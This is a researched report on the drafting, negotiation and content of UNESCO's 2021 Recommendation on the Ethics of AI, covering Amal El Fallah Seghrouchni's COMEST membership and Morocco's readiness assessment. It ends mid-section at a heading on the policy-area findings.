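# Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni and the drafting of the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

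## El Fallah Seghrouchni's place in UNESCO's work on AI ethics

In November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of values, principles and policy proposals for governments. States do not ratify the Recommendation as they would a treaty, and UNESCO can only invite them to apply it through their own laws and policies.

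Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni is a Moroccan computer scientist who made her academic career in Paris. She took her doctorate at Pierre and Marie Curie University and became a professor at Sorbonne University, where, according to a biography by the Dutch research institute HCSS, she created a team on multi-agent systems and led it from 2006 to 2021. In these systems, programs or robots, each with its own information and aims, have to coordinate, bargain or compete in a shared setting, as when drones divide up a search area without a central controller. She has published more than 200 papers and supervised 35 doctorates. In Morocco she became executive president of Ai movement, an artificial intelligence centre at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University. UNESCO has since accepted the centre as a "Category II" centre for Africa, meaning that it works under UNESCO's auspices without being part of the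 organization. She joined the Moroccan government as minister delegate for digital transition and administrative reform on 23 October 2024, according to UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*. The portfolio went to Ahmed Rahhou in the government that took office on 16 October 2026, and his ministry also has artificial intelligence in its title, according to *King Mohammed VI Chairs Appointment Ceremony of New Moroccan Cabinet* (Al Mouahidi, 2026).

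The sources found for this report place El Fallah Seghrouchni in COMEST, UNESCO's standing commission on the ethics of science and technology, and not on the Ad Hoc Expert Group, the panel that drafted the Recommendation. The two bodies had quite different jobs but are easy to confuse, because the same official appointed the members of both and at least one person sat on both.

### COMEST and the Ad Hoc Expert Group

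COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (the acronym is French), dates from 1998. Under the *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), UNESCO's Director-General appoints 18 members after consulting the national commissions and academies of science in the member states. Members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments. Terms last four years, and the Director-General can renew them once; half the seats turn over every two years. The presidents of eleven other bodies also take part: UNESCO's five intergovernmental science programmes, its two bioethics committees and four outside bodies, including the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' organisation concerned with arms control.

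COMEST's role under its statutes is to advise UNESCO on the ethics of science, detect early signs of risk, counsel decision-makers and encourage discussion between scientists, decision-makers and the public. Besides AI, it has worked on water, nanotechnology, energy and climate change. It reports to the Director-General, who passes its conclusions to UNESCO's governing bodies. It is free to recommend international instruments, but its statutes do not give it the task of writing them.

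UNESCO's Director-General appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG) in March 2020 to draft the Recommendation, which the General Conference, the assembly of UNESCO's member states, had ordered in November 2019. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes the group as 24 independent experts, chosen for geographical balance from all of UNESCO's regions. They were appointed for 24 months, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*, although most of the drafting took far less time.

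UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), the working document that AHEG members received before their first discussions, sets out the group's task. The members were to write a draft and revise it after receiving the results of a worldwide consultation. They could decide its content and structure, while UNESCO's permanent staff, the Secretariat, handled translation, distribution and meetings. The member states would negotiate the text in 2021 and had the final say. Even so, a seat on the AHEG gave its holder a direct role in the wording, which a seat on COMEST did not.

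### The evidence on her membership

Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, announced the AHEG on 11 March 2020. Fifteen days later, Sorbonne University's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni appointed to UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics* (2020) reported that El Fallah Seghrouchni had "recently" joined COMEST. The notice describes COMEST's role, size and subjects but doesn't mention the AHEG. If she had sat on both bodies, the university would have had good reason to mention the AHEG, which was in the news and dealt with her own field. By contrast, IEEE RAS's *Edson Prestes joins Unesco's Ethics of Artificial Intelligence group*, from an international society of robotics engineers, named the AHEG when Azoulay invited one of its members, a Brazilian professor, to join.

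On 2 April, Hatim (2020) reported in *Morocco’s Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni Joins UNESCO Ethics Commission* that El Fallah Seghrouchni would serve on COMEST from 2020 to 2023. The article added that UNESCO had the month before appointed another Moroccan academic, Fatima Roumate of Mohammed V University in Rabat, to "a different committee on artificial intelligence", where she and 23 other academics would draft recommendations on the ethics of AI. This description matches the AHEG, which the article does not name. North Africa Post's *Moroccan Fatima Roumate Joins UNESCO Artificial Intelligence Experts Group* gives the size of the group as 24 and the date of its first meeting as 20 to 24 April.

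Two more reports place the two women on different bodies. North Africa Post's *Moroccan Artificial Intelligence Expert Joins UNESCO Ethics Commission* puts El Fallah Seghrouchni in COMEST and Roumate on the other committee. MAP, the Moroccan state news agency, reported El Fallah Seghrouchni's four-year COMEST term and added that UNESCO had picked "another Moroccan", Roumate, for the AI group. These two reports and Hatim's probably share a source, so they should not count as three separate confirmations. The North Africa Post article matches Hatim's nearly sentence for sentence, and all three quote the same tweet, in which El Fallah Seghrouchni called it an honour to serve ethics at UNESCO. Still, whoever wrote the original knew of both appointments and was writing for readers who would have liked to hear of two Moroccans on the drafting group, which makes it better evidence than a report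 on COMEST alone would have been.

Her later biographies are consistent with this. Ai movement's *Biography*, published by the centre she headed, lists COMEST as her UNESCO role. The HCSS biography lists COMEST and a UNESCO expert group on AI and the Futures of Learning, an education project. Neither mentions the AHEG. Both are detailed, down to a nomination for a business analytics award in 2021, so it would be odd for them to omit a place among the 24 people who drafted the first global standard on AI ethics. Someone who reads that she belonged to a UNESCO "expert group" on AI could well mistake the education group for the AHEG.

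El Fallah Seghrouchni's COMEST membership is well established. Her own university reported it at the time, the press gave the dates of her term, and her biographies repeat it. Her absence from the AHEG is an inference, based mostly on sources that would very likely have mentioned her membership but did not. None of the sources found names her as a member, but only UNESCO's own list of the 24 experts would settle the matter.

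El Fallah Seghrouchni's seat on COMEST is not evidence for or against her membership of the AHEG, because a person could belong to both. Engineering News reported that Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, chaired the AHEG while she was a member of COMEST.

Geography provides slightly more evidence, but it is still weak. With 24 places to spread over every region of the world, a second Moroccan would have been surprising. However, she was working in Paris, and nothing found in the rules limited each country to one expert.

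### What COMEST contributed to the Recommendation

COMEST made its clearest contribution before El Fallah Seghrouchni joined. The commission had taken an interest in new technologies since its first session, in Oslo in 1999, and it produced a report on the ethics of robotics in 2017. Its *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, written by an extended working group, followed in February 2019 and served as the technical basis for the debate in which the General Conference decided to have a Recommendation. UNESCO's working document for the AHEG includes a section on COMEST's work as the basis for that decision.

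The study examined AI in relation to UNESCO's own fields. COMEST concluded that the most central ethical issues concerned culture and cultural diversity, education, scientific knowledge, and communication and information. It held that peace, sustainability, gender equality and the particular challenges facing Africa also needed separate attention. A company's code of conduct would tend to start instead with the safety or reliability of a product.

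In UNESCO's summary of the case for a global instrument, AI raises problems that cut across countries, sectors and levels of government, so no single group of actors can deal with them. Any workable answer would require cooperation between states and dialogue between cultures. COMEST therefore looked for principles that very different societies might agree on and that could go into an eventual Recommendation, drawing them from existing international conventions and the literature.

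COMEST arrived at twelve principles: human rights, inclusiveness, flourishing, autonomy, explainability, transparency, awareness and literacy, responsibility, accountability, democracy, good governance, and sustainability. The working document sets these beside fifteen principles from a United Nations roundtable on digital cooperation. Both lists include principles such as transparency, explainability and accountability. Democracy, good governance, sustainability and public literacy appear only on COMEST's list, which lacks the roundtable's principles of privacy, safety and security. COMEST's principles have more to do with the society around the technology than the roundtable's, which focus more on the system itself.

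Some of COMEST's choices carried over into the advice to the AHEG. UNESCO proposed basing the draft on three "foundational values", conditions that must hold before any narrower principle can work. These were respect for human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. The footnotes to COMEST's list mark human rights, inclusiveness and sustainability as the corresponding principles. UNESCO said it made the environment a foundational value because other statements on AI ethics contained little about it, even though the main AI methods needed ever more data and therefore more energy.

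The experts could also use the definition of AI in COMEST's study, which referred to machines that can imitate certain functions of human intelligence, such as perception, learning, reasoning, problem solving and the use of language. UNESCO liked this "functional" approach because it could cover present and future applications, and the experts could use it without settling what AI really is. The alternative it mentioned was the European Commission's much shorter formula, in which AI combines data, algorithms and computing power, but UNESCO pointed out that one can imagine AI that does not need all three.

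The working document was less favourable to the study on its use of the word "responsibility". Lawyers and philosophers use the word in several senses, including having caused a result and having to bear its consequences. COMEST had instead used it for the duty of developers and companies to think about ethics while they build a system, and had kept "accountability" for arrangements for identifying who must answer for an AI-driven decision. UNESCO observed that this departed somewhat from common use and suggested that the AHEG, which was not obliged to copy the study, might consider other terms altogether.

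El Fallah Seghrouchni's term on COMEST began in 2020, the year after the study. The commission's statutes allow it to bring in outside specialists, so she could have been involved earlier, but none of the sources found connects her with the working group that wrote the study.

COMEST's role after the drafts were written is much less clear. In its summary of the process, UNESCO credits the AHEG with writing and revising the text, the Secretariat with incorporating member states' comments, and the states' own experts with the negotiation. The summary does not list a separate step for COMEST. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) was issued under the AHEG's name, and the version in UNESCO (2021) opens in the name of the General Conference. In *Ethical Advice across Scientific and Geographic Borders* (2021), an article about COMEST, the chemist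 Leiv Sydnes wrote that the commission had worked extensively on digital technologies over the previous three or four years. He discussed connected devices, AI and the waste they produce, and mentioned a nearly finished study of land use, but he did not mention a review of the Recommendation.

The commission's calendar may be part of the explanation. COMEST holds an ordinary session only once every two years and elects its president there. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, chaired it from 2019 to 2021, according to University of Twente's *UNESCO World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology*. If those years mark two successive ordinary sessions, the AHEG did all its drafting between them. The Director-General can call extraordinary sessions, and members can exchange comments without a formal meeting. Ruttkamp-Bloem's membership of both bodies also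 gave the commission an informal link to the drafting group. So COMEST may well have discussed the drafts in 2020 and 2021, and El Fallah Seghrouchni may have taken part. None of the sources found records such a discussion, or any comment, amendment or passage of the Recommendation that came from her.

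## How the text was drafted, consulted on and negotiated

The AHEG wrote the text and revised it once, between March and September 2020. UNESCO's Secretariat and the member states then worked on it until June 2021. They kept the experts' structure of values, principles and policy areas, but changed much of the wording and seem to have added the clause against social scoring and mass surveillance.

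### The mandate and the first version

In November 2019, the General Conference adopted 40 C/Resolution 37, which gave the Director-General until the next session, in 2021, to submit a text. The resolution specified a recommendation, as UNESCO told the experts, so the states had ruled out a treaty before drafting began. Some of them still spent time in 2021 making that explicit in the text.

The Secretariat's working document for the experts followed on 10 April 2020. Because of the pandemic, the 24 experts worked entirely online and took about six weeks. Their draft, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), came out on 15 May and had 111 numbered paragraphs.

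The experts kept the working document's three foundational values in some form and added human dignity, living in harmony and trustworthiness, which made six. Below these they put twelve principles in two groups, one on relations between people and AI systems, including privacy and human oversight, and one on properties of the systems, such as safety and fairness. The policy part had eleven "policy actions" under five broad goals.

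### The consultations of summer 2020

UNESCO consulted on this version from June to August 2020. A public online consultation drew more than 800 responses. UNESCO also held online regional and subregional meetings with host countries and institutions in every region, and more than 500 people took part. Partner organizations ran workshops for about 500 more. UNESCO counted over 50,000 comments, or nearly 30 per response or participant, so many were probably short remarks on single paragraphs. In the Arab region, to which Morocco belongs, more than 60 young people joined sessions in Arabic, English and French from 7 to 9 July, according to India Education Diary (2020).

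The rest of the United Nations had its own consultation. India Education Diary's *UN System wide consultation on Ethics of AI* reported that 37 UN entities discussed the text on 29 July at an online meeting chaired by Guy Ryder, head of the International Labour Organization. Their joint comments, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), were finalised on 26 August, five days before the experts met again. UNESCO led the group of agencies that drafted the comments, according to the Board, so they were not entirely an outside opinion.

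The UN bodies called the first version a solid foundation but asked for many changes. They wanted fewer values, with less overlap between them, and specific objectives as well as a general aim. They did not see the logic of the two groups of principles and asked, for instance, why fairness counted as a property of the technology. They wanted guidance for cases in which principles conflict, such as when a developer needs more personal data to reduce bias but collecting it would intrude on privacy. They also wanted ethical impact assessment, in which a government or company examines a system's likely effects on people and society, to be more prominent.

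### The experts' revision

The AHEG held its second meeting, again online, from 31 August to 4 September, according to DevelopmentAid's *Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020). The first draft followed on 7 September.

The September draft includes much of what the UN bodies had asked for. The experts cut the six values to four and the twelve principles to ten, dropped the two groups, listed five objectives and made ethical impact assessment the first policy area. They also added a paragraph recommending "social dialogue" to handle trade-offs between principles, as the UN bodies had suggested. Other respondents may well have made the same requests, so these matches are weak evidence of influence. Two passages are stronger evidence because their wording is almost identical. The UN bodies wrote that technologies should provide "new means to advocate, defend and exercise human rights",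 and that "privacy-protective data access frameworks" would make AI safer. Both phrases are in the September draft but not in the May version. The experts either took them from the UN comments or drew on the same source as the UN bodies.

The UN bodies had less success with their request for a simpler policy part. The experts replaced the eleven policy actions with ten policy areas, but this part grew from 59 paragraphs to 83.

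The revision also reversed the experts' position on sharing code and datasets. In May they had written that transparency "does not usually include sharing specific code or datasets", but in September they wrote that it might require this where serious harm to human rights was foreseeable. They also strengthened the passage on an international legal framework for AI, so that states were to develop and implement one rather than "consider" developing one. The UN bodies had urged the AHEG to be more assertive on this.

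### From the experts to the states

UNESCO sent the September draft to its member states and asked for written comments by the end of the year. Forty-eight states replied, about a quarter of the membership, along with two observers. The Secretariat spent January and February 2021 incorporating the comments, and in March it sent out the new draft with UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021). The draft now had eleven policy areas. Judging by the headings of the earlier and later texts, the new one was communication and information.

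The special committee of technical and legal experts nominated by the states met online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. Around 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. The observers included the United States, which was not then a member of UNESCO. Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired the meetings. Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia wrote the final report for UNESCO, and that report is the main source for what the states argued about.

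With the states' agreement, Al Mulla tried to limit the argument from the start by admitting only amendments that mattered greatly to a country, concerned the substance and did not weaken a text that was already non-binding. After five days, the committee had still covered only about 25 of the 141 paragraphs and left several of those unresolved.

The states therefore held additional talks between the two sessions, on 12 days spread over three weeks. About 130 experts from 70 countries went through paragraphs 26 to 134 and more than 300 amendments in a little over 40 hours, or roughly eight minutes per amendment. The experts could not take decisions in these talks, but they were largely the same people who sat in the committee. In June the committee approved most of their proposals paragraph by paragraph, though some states reopened points.

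### What the states disagreed about

Several of the disputes concerned the relation between ethics and law. In the September draft, the experts had written that ethical principles could give guidance where legal norms were unclear or did not yet exist. Some states feared that readers would conclude that human rights law was no longer adequate and that ethics should replace it. The AHEG's chair told them that the experts had no such intention. The states still insisted that human rights law come first, with ethics as a source of guidance, and the approved text no longer refers to gaps in the law.

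Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights and digital policy organization, had raised the same objection from outside. In its April review, *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), GPD argued that a separate ethical framework could give governments an excuse to adopt weaker standards than human rights law set. In August, it found the final text more firmly based on human rights but still objected to undefined terms such as "ethical values" and "just" societies.

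The states also argued over what to call a right. The experts had written that people "have the right to be aware" when an algorithm contributes to a decision about them. Some states would accept only rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the approved text says that people "should be fully informed" instead. Privacy remained a right, although Britain and Singapore preferred the Declaration's wording, which protects people from arbitrary interference. The approved text also keeps the experts' sentence on sharing code and datasets, with small changes. Singapore had warned that the sentence did not specify who should receive the code and so could endanger privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity.

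The list of grounds on which nobody should face discrimination took even longer to settle. In April the committee did not approve a working group's proposal for the list, but the states accepted the same proposal in later talks. The September draft had named sexual orientation and gender identity. The approved list omits both, though it ends with "any other grounds", which could cover them. Geingos did not record which grounds had divided the states, but she noted that Russia objected to the term "gender diversity" elsewhere in the text and that the other states kept it.

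Most of the objections that she attributed to a named country came from Russia and Iran. Both wanted to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights from a passage on respect for local customs and religions. They failed because the other states regarded the passage as a delicate compromise. Iran also asked repeatedly for language against "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions, which it said held back AI in the countries subject to them. Most states replied that sanctions lay outside UNESCO's mandate, and Iran got only the words "including through multilateralism" in the preamble. Iran had more success on development, and the preamble now cites the 1986 UN declaration on the right to development.

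Other disputes were about how much the text would require of governments. Russia proposed that states should apply it "on a voluntary basis". Several states thought this was obvious but agreed to add the words, then cited them as a reason not to soften the next passage, which was on business. Russia also objected to the readiness assessment and the ethical impact assessment, saying that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. The states kept both but specified that UNESCO would help "interested" members. Japan accepted a clause against giving AI systems legal personality but asked the others not to end the discussion permanently.

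Morocco's only recorded objection, which Poland shared, was technical. Both countries were unhappy that the text referred to states' "constitutional practice" instead of their constitutions, which they regarded as different. Geingos did not name the delegates who raised this, and none of the sources found connects El Fallah Seghrouchni with the objection or with the Moroccan delegation.

When the states shortened the text, they deleted the long lists of organizations that UNESCO was to work with, since any list would leave someone out and soon go out of date. After asking Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for social and human sciences, for clarification, they made an exception for COMEST and the two bioethics committees because of their specific mandates in ethics. COMEST therefore has a named role in promoting the Recommendation, regardless of what, if anything, it contributed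 to the drafts.

### Adoption in November 2021

The committee finished on 25 June, and its text went to the General Conference, which met in Paris from 9 to 24 November. Russia, China and some other states raised further technical amendments there, according to *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a briefing by Japan's communications ministry (総務省). Many other states welcomed the text as it was, and the conference adopted it without substantive changes.

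Sources differ on the day of adoption, and UNESCO's own pages give both 23 and 24 November. The adopted text, published as UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is dated 23 November, which is the better date to use. A policy tracker's entry on the Recommendation gives 24 November, perhaps because the session closed that day. According to the press release reproduced in India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, Azoulay presented the standard on "Thursday", which was 25 November, but the states had already adopted it by then.

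### Two passages compared

The successive texts show roughly who changed what. The AHEG made the changes between May and September 2020, and those between September 2020 and June 2021 came from the states, through either the Secretariat's revision or the negotiation.

In May the experts wrote in the preamble of the "profound influence" that AI "may have" on societies, ecosystems and human lives. In September they moved this passage to the very beginning and stated the effect as a fact, the "profound and dynamic impact" of AI. By June the phrase had become "profound and dynamic positive and negative impacts", and the General Conference left it like that. In the same months the preamble also gained a statement that all countries can benefit from AI, and a warning against hampering innovation was extended to cover development. The experts had already mentioned benefits, but the states evidently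 wanted more about them.

Paragraph 26, on proportionality, which sets conditions for choosing an AI method, changed much more. In the May version, the method had to suit its aim and context and could not have an "excessive" negative effect on the foundational values, so some infringement was allowed. In September the experts deleted "excessive", required the aim to be legitimate and the method to have a rigorous scientific basis, and added that humans must have the final say in life-and-death decisions. Neither version mentioned mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result).

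The March 2021 draft still contained the sentence on life-and-death decisions. In April, GPD quoted it and called it far too narrow because it would not cover, for example, a court's sentencing decision. GPD's review did not mention a clause on social scoring, though a human rights organization would have had good reason to welcome one.

The version that the committee approved in June, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), goes further. Governments and companies must justify using AI at all, not only their choice of method. The use of AI must not violate human rights, and humans must have the final say where a decision is hard to reverse. The paragraph ends with a new sentence: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes."

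In August GPD welcomed the fact that the text "now" referred to these uses. Paragraph 26 was also the first that the states took up in their talks between the two sessions. Most likely, a state proposed the sentence in the spring of 2021, months after the AHEG had finished its draft. If so, even a member of the AHEG could not claim to have written it as part of the group's work. Geingos's report does not mention the sentence, so it is not known who proposed it or whether anyone resisted it. The omission is a little surprising, because she recorded objections to much less important wording.

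The General Conference kept the sentence, and Ramos later defended it on the ground that such technologies are invasive and infringe human rights. She did not single out any country or company, according to South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. The newspaper called the sentence a ban, which is too strong because the wording is "should not" and states apply the text voluntarily. Paragraph 26 also does not define social scoring or mass surveillance. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for this kind of surveillance.

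## What the adopted Recommendation says and asks of states

The adopted text has a preamble and 141 numbered paragraphs. The first eight cover scope and aims. Values and principles follow (paragraphs 9 to 47), then the policy areas (48 to 130), monitoring (131 to 134) and a few closing provisions. The policy part makes up more than half of the paragraphs and contains most of the instructions to governments.

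### What the text covers

Paragraph 1 limits the Recommendation to ethical questions within UNESCO's mandate, so the text covers schools and museums at length and does not mention weapons. Paragraph 3 names COMEST's 2019 study as the source for the emphasis on UNESCO's own fields, which is the most direct trace of COMEST's work in the final text.

The states chose not to define AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. Paragraph 2 instead describes AI systems as systems that process data and information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, typically including reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. Their methods include machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, and "machine reasoning", such as search and scheduling. It is debatable whether a program that only follows hand-written rules fits this description,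 because the paragraph also refers to a capacity to learn.

The Recommendation applies to the whole life of a system, from research to disassembly, including trade and financing. Anyone involved in at least one stage, including end-users, is an "AI actor". Under paragraph 4, states are AI actors themselves and also make the rules for everyone else.

### The values and principles

In paragraph 10, values are "motivating ideals" that shape laws and policies, while principles "unpack" the values so that people can apply them. Human dignity, for instance, is a value, and the requirement that some person or organization answer for what an AI system does is part of a principle. The text does not assign each principle to a particular value.

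There are four values:

- **Human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity** (13–16). AI should not harm or subordinate anyone, and machines that care for people must not treat them as objects.
- **Environment and ecosystem flourishing** (17–18). Everyone involved must obey environmental law and should reduce the carbon footprint of AI.
- **Diversity and inclusiveness** (19–21). All groups should be able to take part, and people should remain free to choose how they live, including whether to use AI.
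- **Peaceful, just and interconnected societies** (22–24). AI should not divide people or turn them against each other. This is the vaguest of the four, and a legislator would struggle to do much with its "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity".

The ten principles are closer to rules:

| Principle | Paragraphs | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | 25–26 | Use AI only as far as a legitimate aim requires, and assess the risks where harm is possible |
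| Safety and security | 27 | Prevent unwanted harm and remove weaknesses that attackers could exploit |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 28–30 | Minimise biased results, provide a remedy for discrimination, and share the benefits of AI within and between countries |
| Sustainability | 31 | Keep assessing the effects of AI against social, economic and environmental goals |
| Right to privacy, and data protection | 32–34 | Process personal data only for a legitimate aim and on a valid legal basis |
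| Human oversight and determination | 35–36 | Make sure that a person or legal entity is responsible at every stage |
| Transparency and explainability | 37–41 | Tell people when AI informs a decision, and make the outcome understandable |
| Responsibility and accountability | 42–43 | Set up audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers |
| Awareness and literacy | 44–45 | Teach the public about AI, data and their effects on human rights |
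| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration | 46–47 | Respect national sovereignty over data, and give affected groups a part in governance |

Paragraph 11 says that the Recommendation's principles can conflict in practice. It calls for a case-by-case assessment guided by proportionality and human rights, and does not rank the principles.

### Proportionality, oversight and transparency

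Proportionality is the first principle in the list, and it begins by conceding that AI does not necessarily make people or ecosystems flourish. Paragraph 26 therefore sets tests for the use of AI, covering its aim, human rights, context and scientific basis. Software that claimed to judge job applicants' honesty from their faces would probably fail the scientific test, however legitimate the employer's aim. Paragraph 86, in the policy area on the environment, adds that caution should prevail if nobody can show that an application will work as intended or that its safeguards justify its use.

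The Recommendation treats human oversight mainly as a matter of responsibility. Paragraph 36 allows people to hand control to AI "in limited contexts" for the sake of effectiveness, but the decision and the responsibility remain theirs. Oversight also includes public oversight, so an official watching a screen may not be enough. The Recommendation says life-and-death decisions should stay with humans only "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions. It also sets no test of whether oversight is real, so an official who approves hundreds of automated recommendations a day, with no time to read the files, could count as the human who made the final decision.

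The principle of transparency and explainability has the most qualifications. People who learn that an algorithm informed a decision should be able to ask for an explanation. If the decision affects their rights, they should also have access to the reasons and be able to put their case to a staff member who can correct it. But the degree of transparency should be "appropriate to the context and impact", and under paragraph 38 transparency may have to give way to privacy, safety or security.

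Paragraph 40 extends explainability to how "each algorithmic building block" works and contributes to the result. Nobody can yet explain large neural networks in such detail. The wording partly allows for this, since outcomes "should aim to be" understandable. The paragraph more firmly requires a meaningful explanation of any decision whose effects on the user are not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk.

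### The policy areas

The eleven policy areas are ethical impact assessment; ethical governance and stewardship; data policy; development and international cooperation; environment and ecosystems; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; and health and social well-being. Some provisions are quite specific. For example, a year before ChatGPT came out, paragraph 125, under health, recommended guidelines on chatbots and companion robots for children.

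**Ethical impact assessment** (50–53) is the main tool for turning the principles into a procedure. An assessment should pay particular attention to vulnerable people, labour rights and the environment. Developers should broadly test systems that could endanger human rights before releasing them, in real-world conditions if necessary. Governments should set out a procedure, especially for their own public authorities, that includes outside review and citizen participation. They should publish the assessments "where appropriate", so a reluctant ministry could easily avoid publishing them. The four paragraphs do not specify which systems are risky enough to need an assessment. The states left the detailed method to UNESCO (49 and 131).

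**Data policy** (71–77) has to balance people's control over their personal data against wider data sharing. Under paragraph 73, individuals should be able to see and erase their personal data in AI systems, with some exceptions, and an independent body should supervise this. Erasure is difficult because a model trained on a record may retain traces of it after the company deletes the original. Paragraphs 75 and 77 favour open repositories of publicly funded data and code, as well as wider access to data held by companies. Paragraph 76 encourages datasets broken down by gender and other characteristics, which help researchers find discrimination, but paragraph 74 lists the same characteristics among the sensitive data that need full security.

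On **gender** (87–93), the states addressed much more than biased algorithms. The Recommendation asks governments to set aside money in their budgets for gender-related schemes, include a gender action plan in their digital policies and support women who start companies or do research in AI. Paragraph 89 lists the gaps that AI should help close, including unequal pay and the unequal division of unpaid care work. AI policy alone could hardly close these gaps, but the budget provision is one of the easier ones to check, since it only requires finding out whether a government has set aside the funds.

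The area of **culture** (94–100) includes the most detailed passage on language. Under paragraph 95, states are to examine how automated translation and voice assistants affect the nuances of human speech. These tools can help people understand each other across cultures, but they can also lead people to use smaller languages less, until endangered languages, dialects and tonal variations disappear. Paragraph 94 encourages the use of AI to preserve endangered and indigenous languages, and paragraph 106, under education, adds AI ethics courses in those languages. Under paragraph 98, recommendation algorithms should make local works easier to find. The states agreed to little on copyright beyond research. Paragraph 99 leaves open whether the law should protect works made with AI, and governments are only to assess how AI affects the owners of works used to train it.

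### An example: allocating welfare benefits

Suppose that a welfare ministry wants to buy an algorithm that ranks applications for housing benefit and flags some of them as possible fraud.

Under paragraph 57, the ministry should first assess whether AI is appropriate. If a simple formula based on income and household size would work as well, that counts against the purchase. If AI is appropriate, the ministry should choose a suitable method, check whether using it would violate the state's human rights obligations, and prohibit the use if it would. This is one of the few places where the text specifies what should follow a bad result.

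An ethical impact assessment comes next, with outside review (53). The reviewers would have to examine the training data closely (71). If inspectors had mostly investigated poor immigrant districts, the algorithm could learn to flag people from those districts. Paragraph 29 requires all reasonable efforts to avoid such results. The ministry would also need a lawful basis for using the applicants' data (33) and extra protection for health or criminal records (74).

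Once the system is running, independent authorities should monitor its social and economic effects, because paragraph 62 lists welfare as a sensitive use. A rejected applicant should learn that an algorithm was involved, receive the reasons and be able to reach an official who can correct the decision (38). It is less clear whether a human must make the final decision. Paragraph 26 requires this where the effects are hard to reverse. The ministry might argue that a refusal is reversible because it can pay the benefit later, but a family could lose its home in the meantime. Either way, the ministry could not blame the software, because responsibility stays with people and legal entities (42 and 68).

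The sentence on social scoring, which reads like a ban, might also apply. Most people wouldn't call a ranking by income and household size social scoring, but one that used applicants' purchases or online posts would come much closer.

All of this depends on whether and how the country has implemented the Recommendation. An applicant can challenge the decision only if a national law or an existing human rights treaty gives her the right to do so.

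### Legal force and the surveillance objection

States apply the Recommendation voluntarily, and under paragraph 141 it does not replace or alter their obligations under international law. A government bound by a privacy treaty, for example, remains bound by that treaty even if it ignores the Recommendation.

States are to monitor their own policies "credibly and transparently" (131) and "may wish to consider" an ethics commission or an observatory to do so (134). The monitoring chapter has no penalties and no reporting timetable. Azoulay said at the time of adoption that UNESCO would ask its members to report regularly on their progress and practices, according to TRENDS MENA.

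This light supervision matters most for mass surveillance. IPS objected that some member states already use AI for it and often target minorities and dissidents, including writers and artists. The agency did not name the states. UNESCO officials acknowledged "difficult conversations" before the adoption. When journalists asked what would become of an essentially non-binding text, the officials answered that states realised the world "needs" it and that it was a step in the right direction.

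That reply relies on the goodwill of governments, which the critics doubted. Paragraph 11 also permits limits on human rights that are lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate, so a government could present a network of face-recognition cameras as a justified limit on privacy and deny that it amounts to mass surveillance. A better argument for the sentence than the officials' is that lawyers, journalists and opposition politicians can now quote a standard their own government helped to adopt, and paragraph 141 prevents anyone from reading the text as approval for acts against human rights. This may help in countries where critics can speak freely, but IPS probably had other countries in mind.

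### The readiness assessment in Morocco

Much of UNESCO's practical work has gone into the readiness assessment provided for in paragraph 49. It covers five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Experts collect figures and descriptions for each and consult officials, companies, academics and civil society, and UNESCO then recommends policies. According to UNESCO (2025), the assessment was under way in more than 70 countries by November 2025, with money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Japan and the European Commission, among others. It has often found problems more basic than the ethics of algorithms. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had an internet connection, compared with 44% in towns. In Senegal, farming and environmental tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in the countryside and in local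 languages.

Morocco, one of four pilot countries, announced in March 2022 that it would apply the Recommendation, and a steering committee first met that November. UNESCO published the results in 2024 as *Rapport d’évaluation de l’état de préparation à l’intelligence artificielle*, which made Morocco the first country in Africa or the Arab world to complete the assessment. More than 300 people from about fifty institutions took part in the consultations. The acknowledgements single out Saida Belouali, the expert who ran the assessment and prepared the report, and Ghita Mezzour, then the minister for digital transition. They do not name El Fallah Seghrouchni, who succeeded Mezzour later in 2024, although the report mentions that Ai movement had become a UNESCO centre.

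UNESCO found that Morocco had a reasonable legal base but no law or official national strategy specifically on AI. The country had laws on electronic transactions, consumer protection, data protection and cybercrime. But the data protection law dated from 2009 and needed updating, and there were no rules on who must pay for damage caused by AI or on how public bodies should buy AI systems. In the housing benefit example, the ministry would have had no special rules to follow when buying the algorithm, and a wrongly rejected applicant would have had to rely on general law for compensation. The data protection law also exempts data processed for national defence and state security, where mass surveillance is most likely.

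The findings on the policy areas were mixed:

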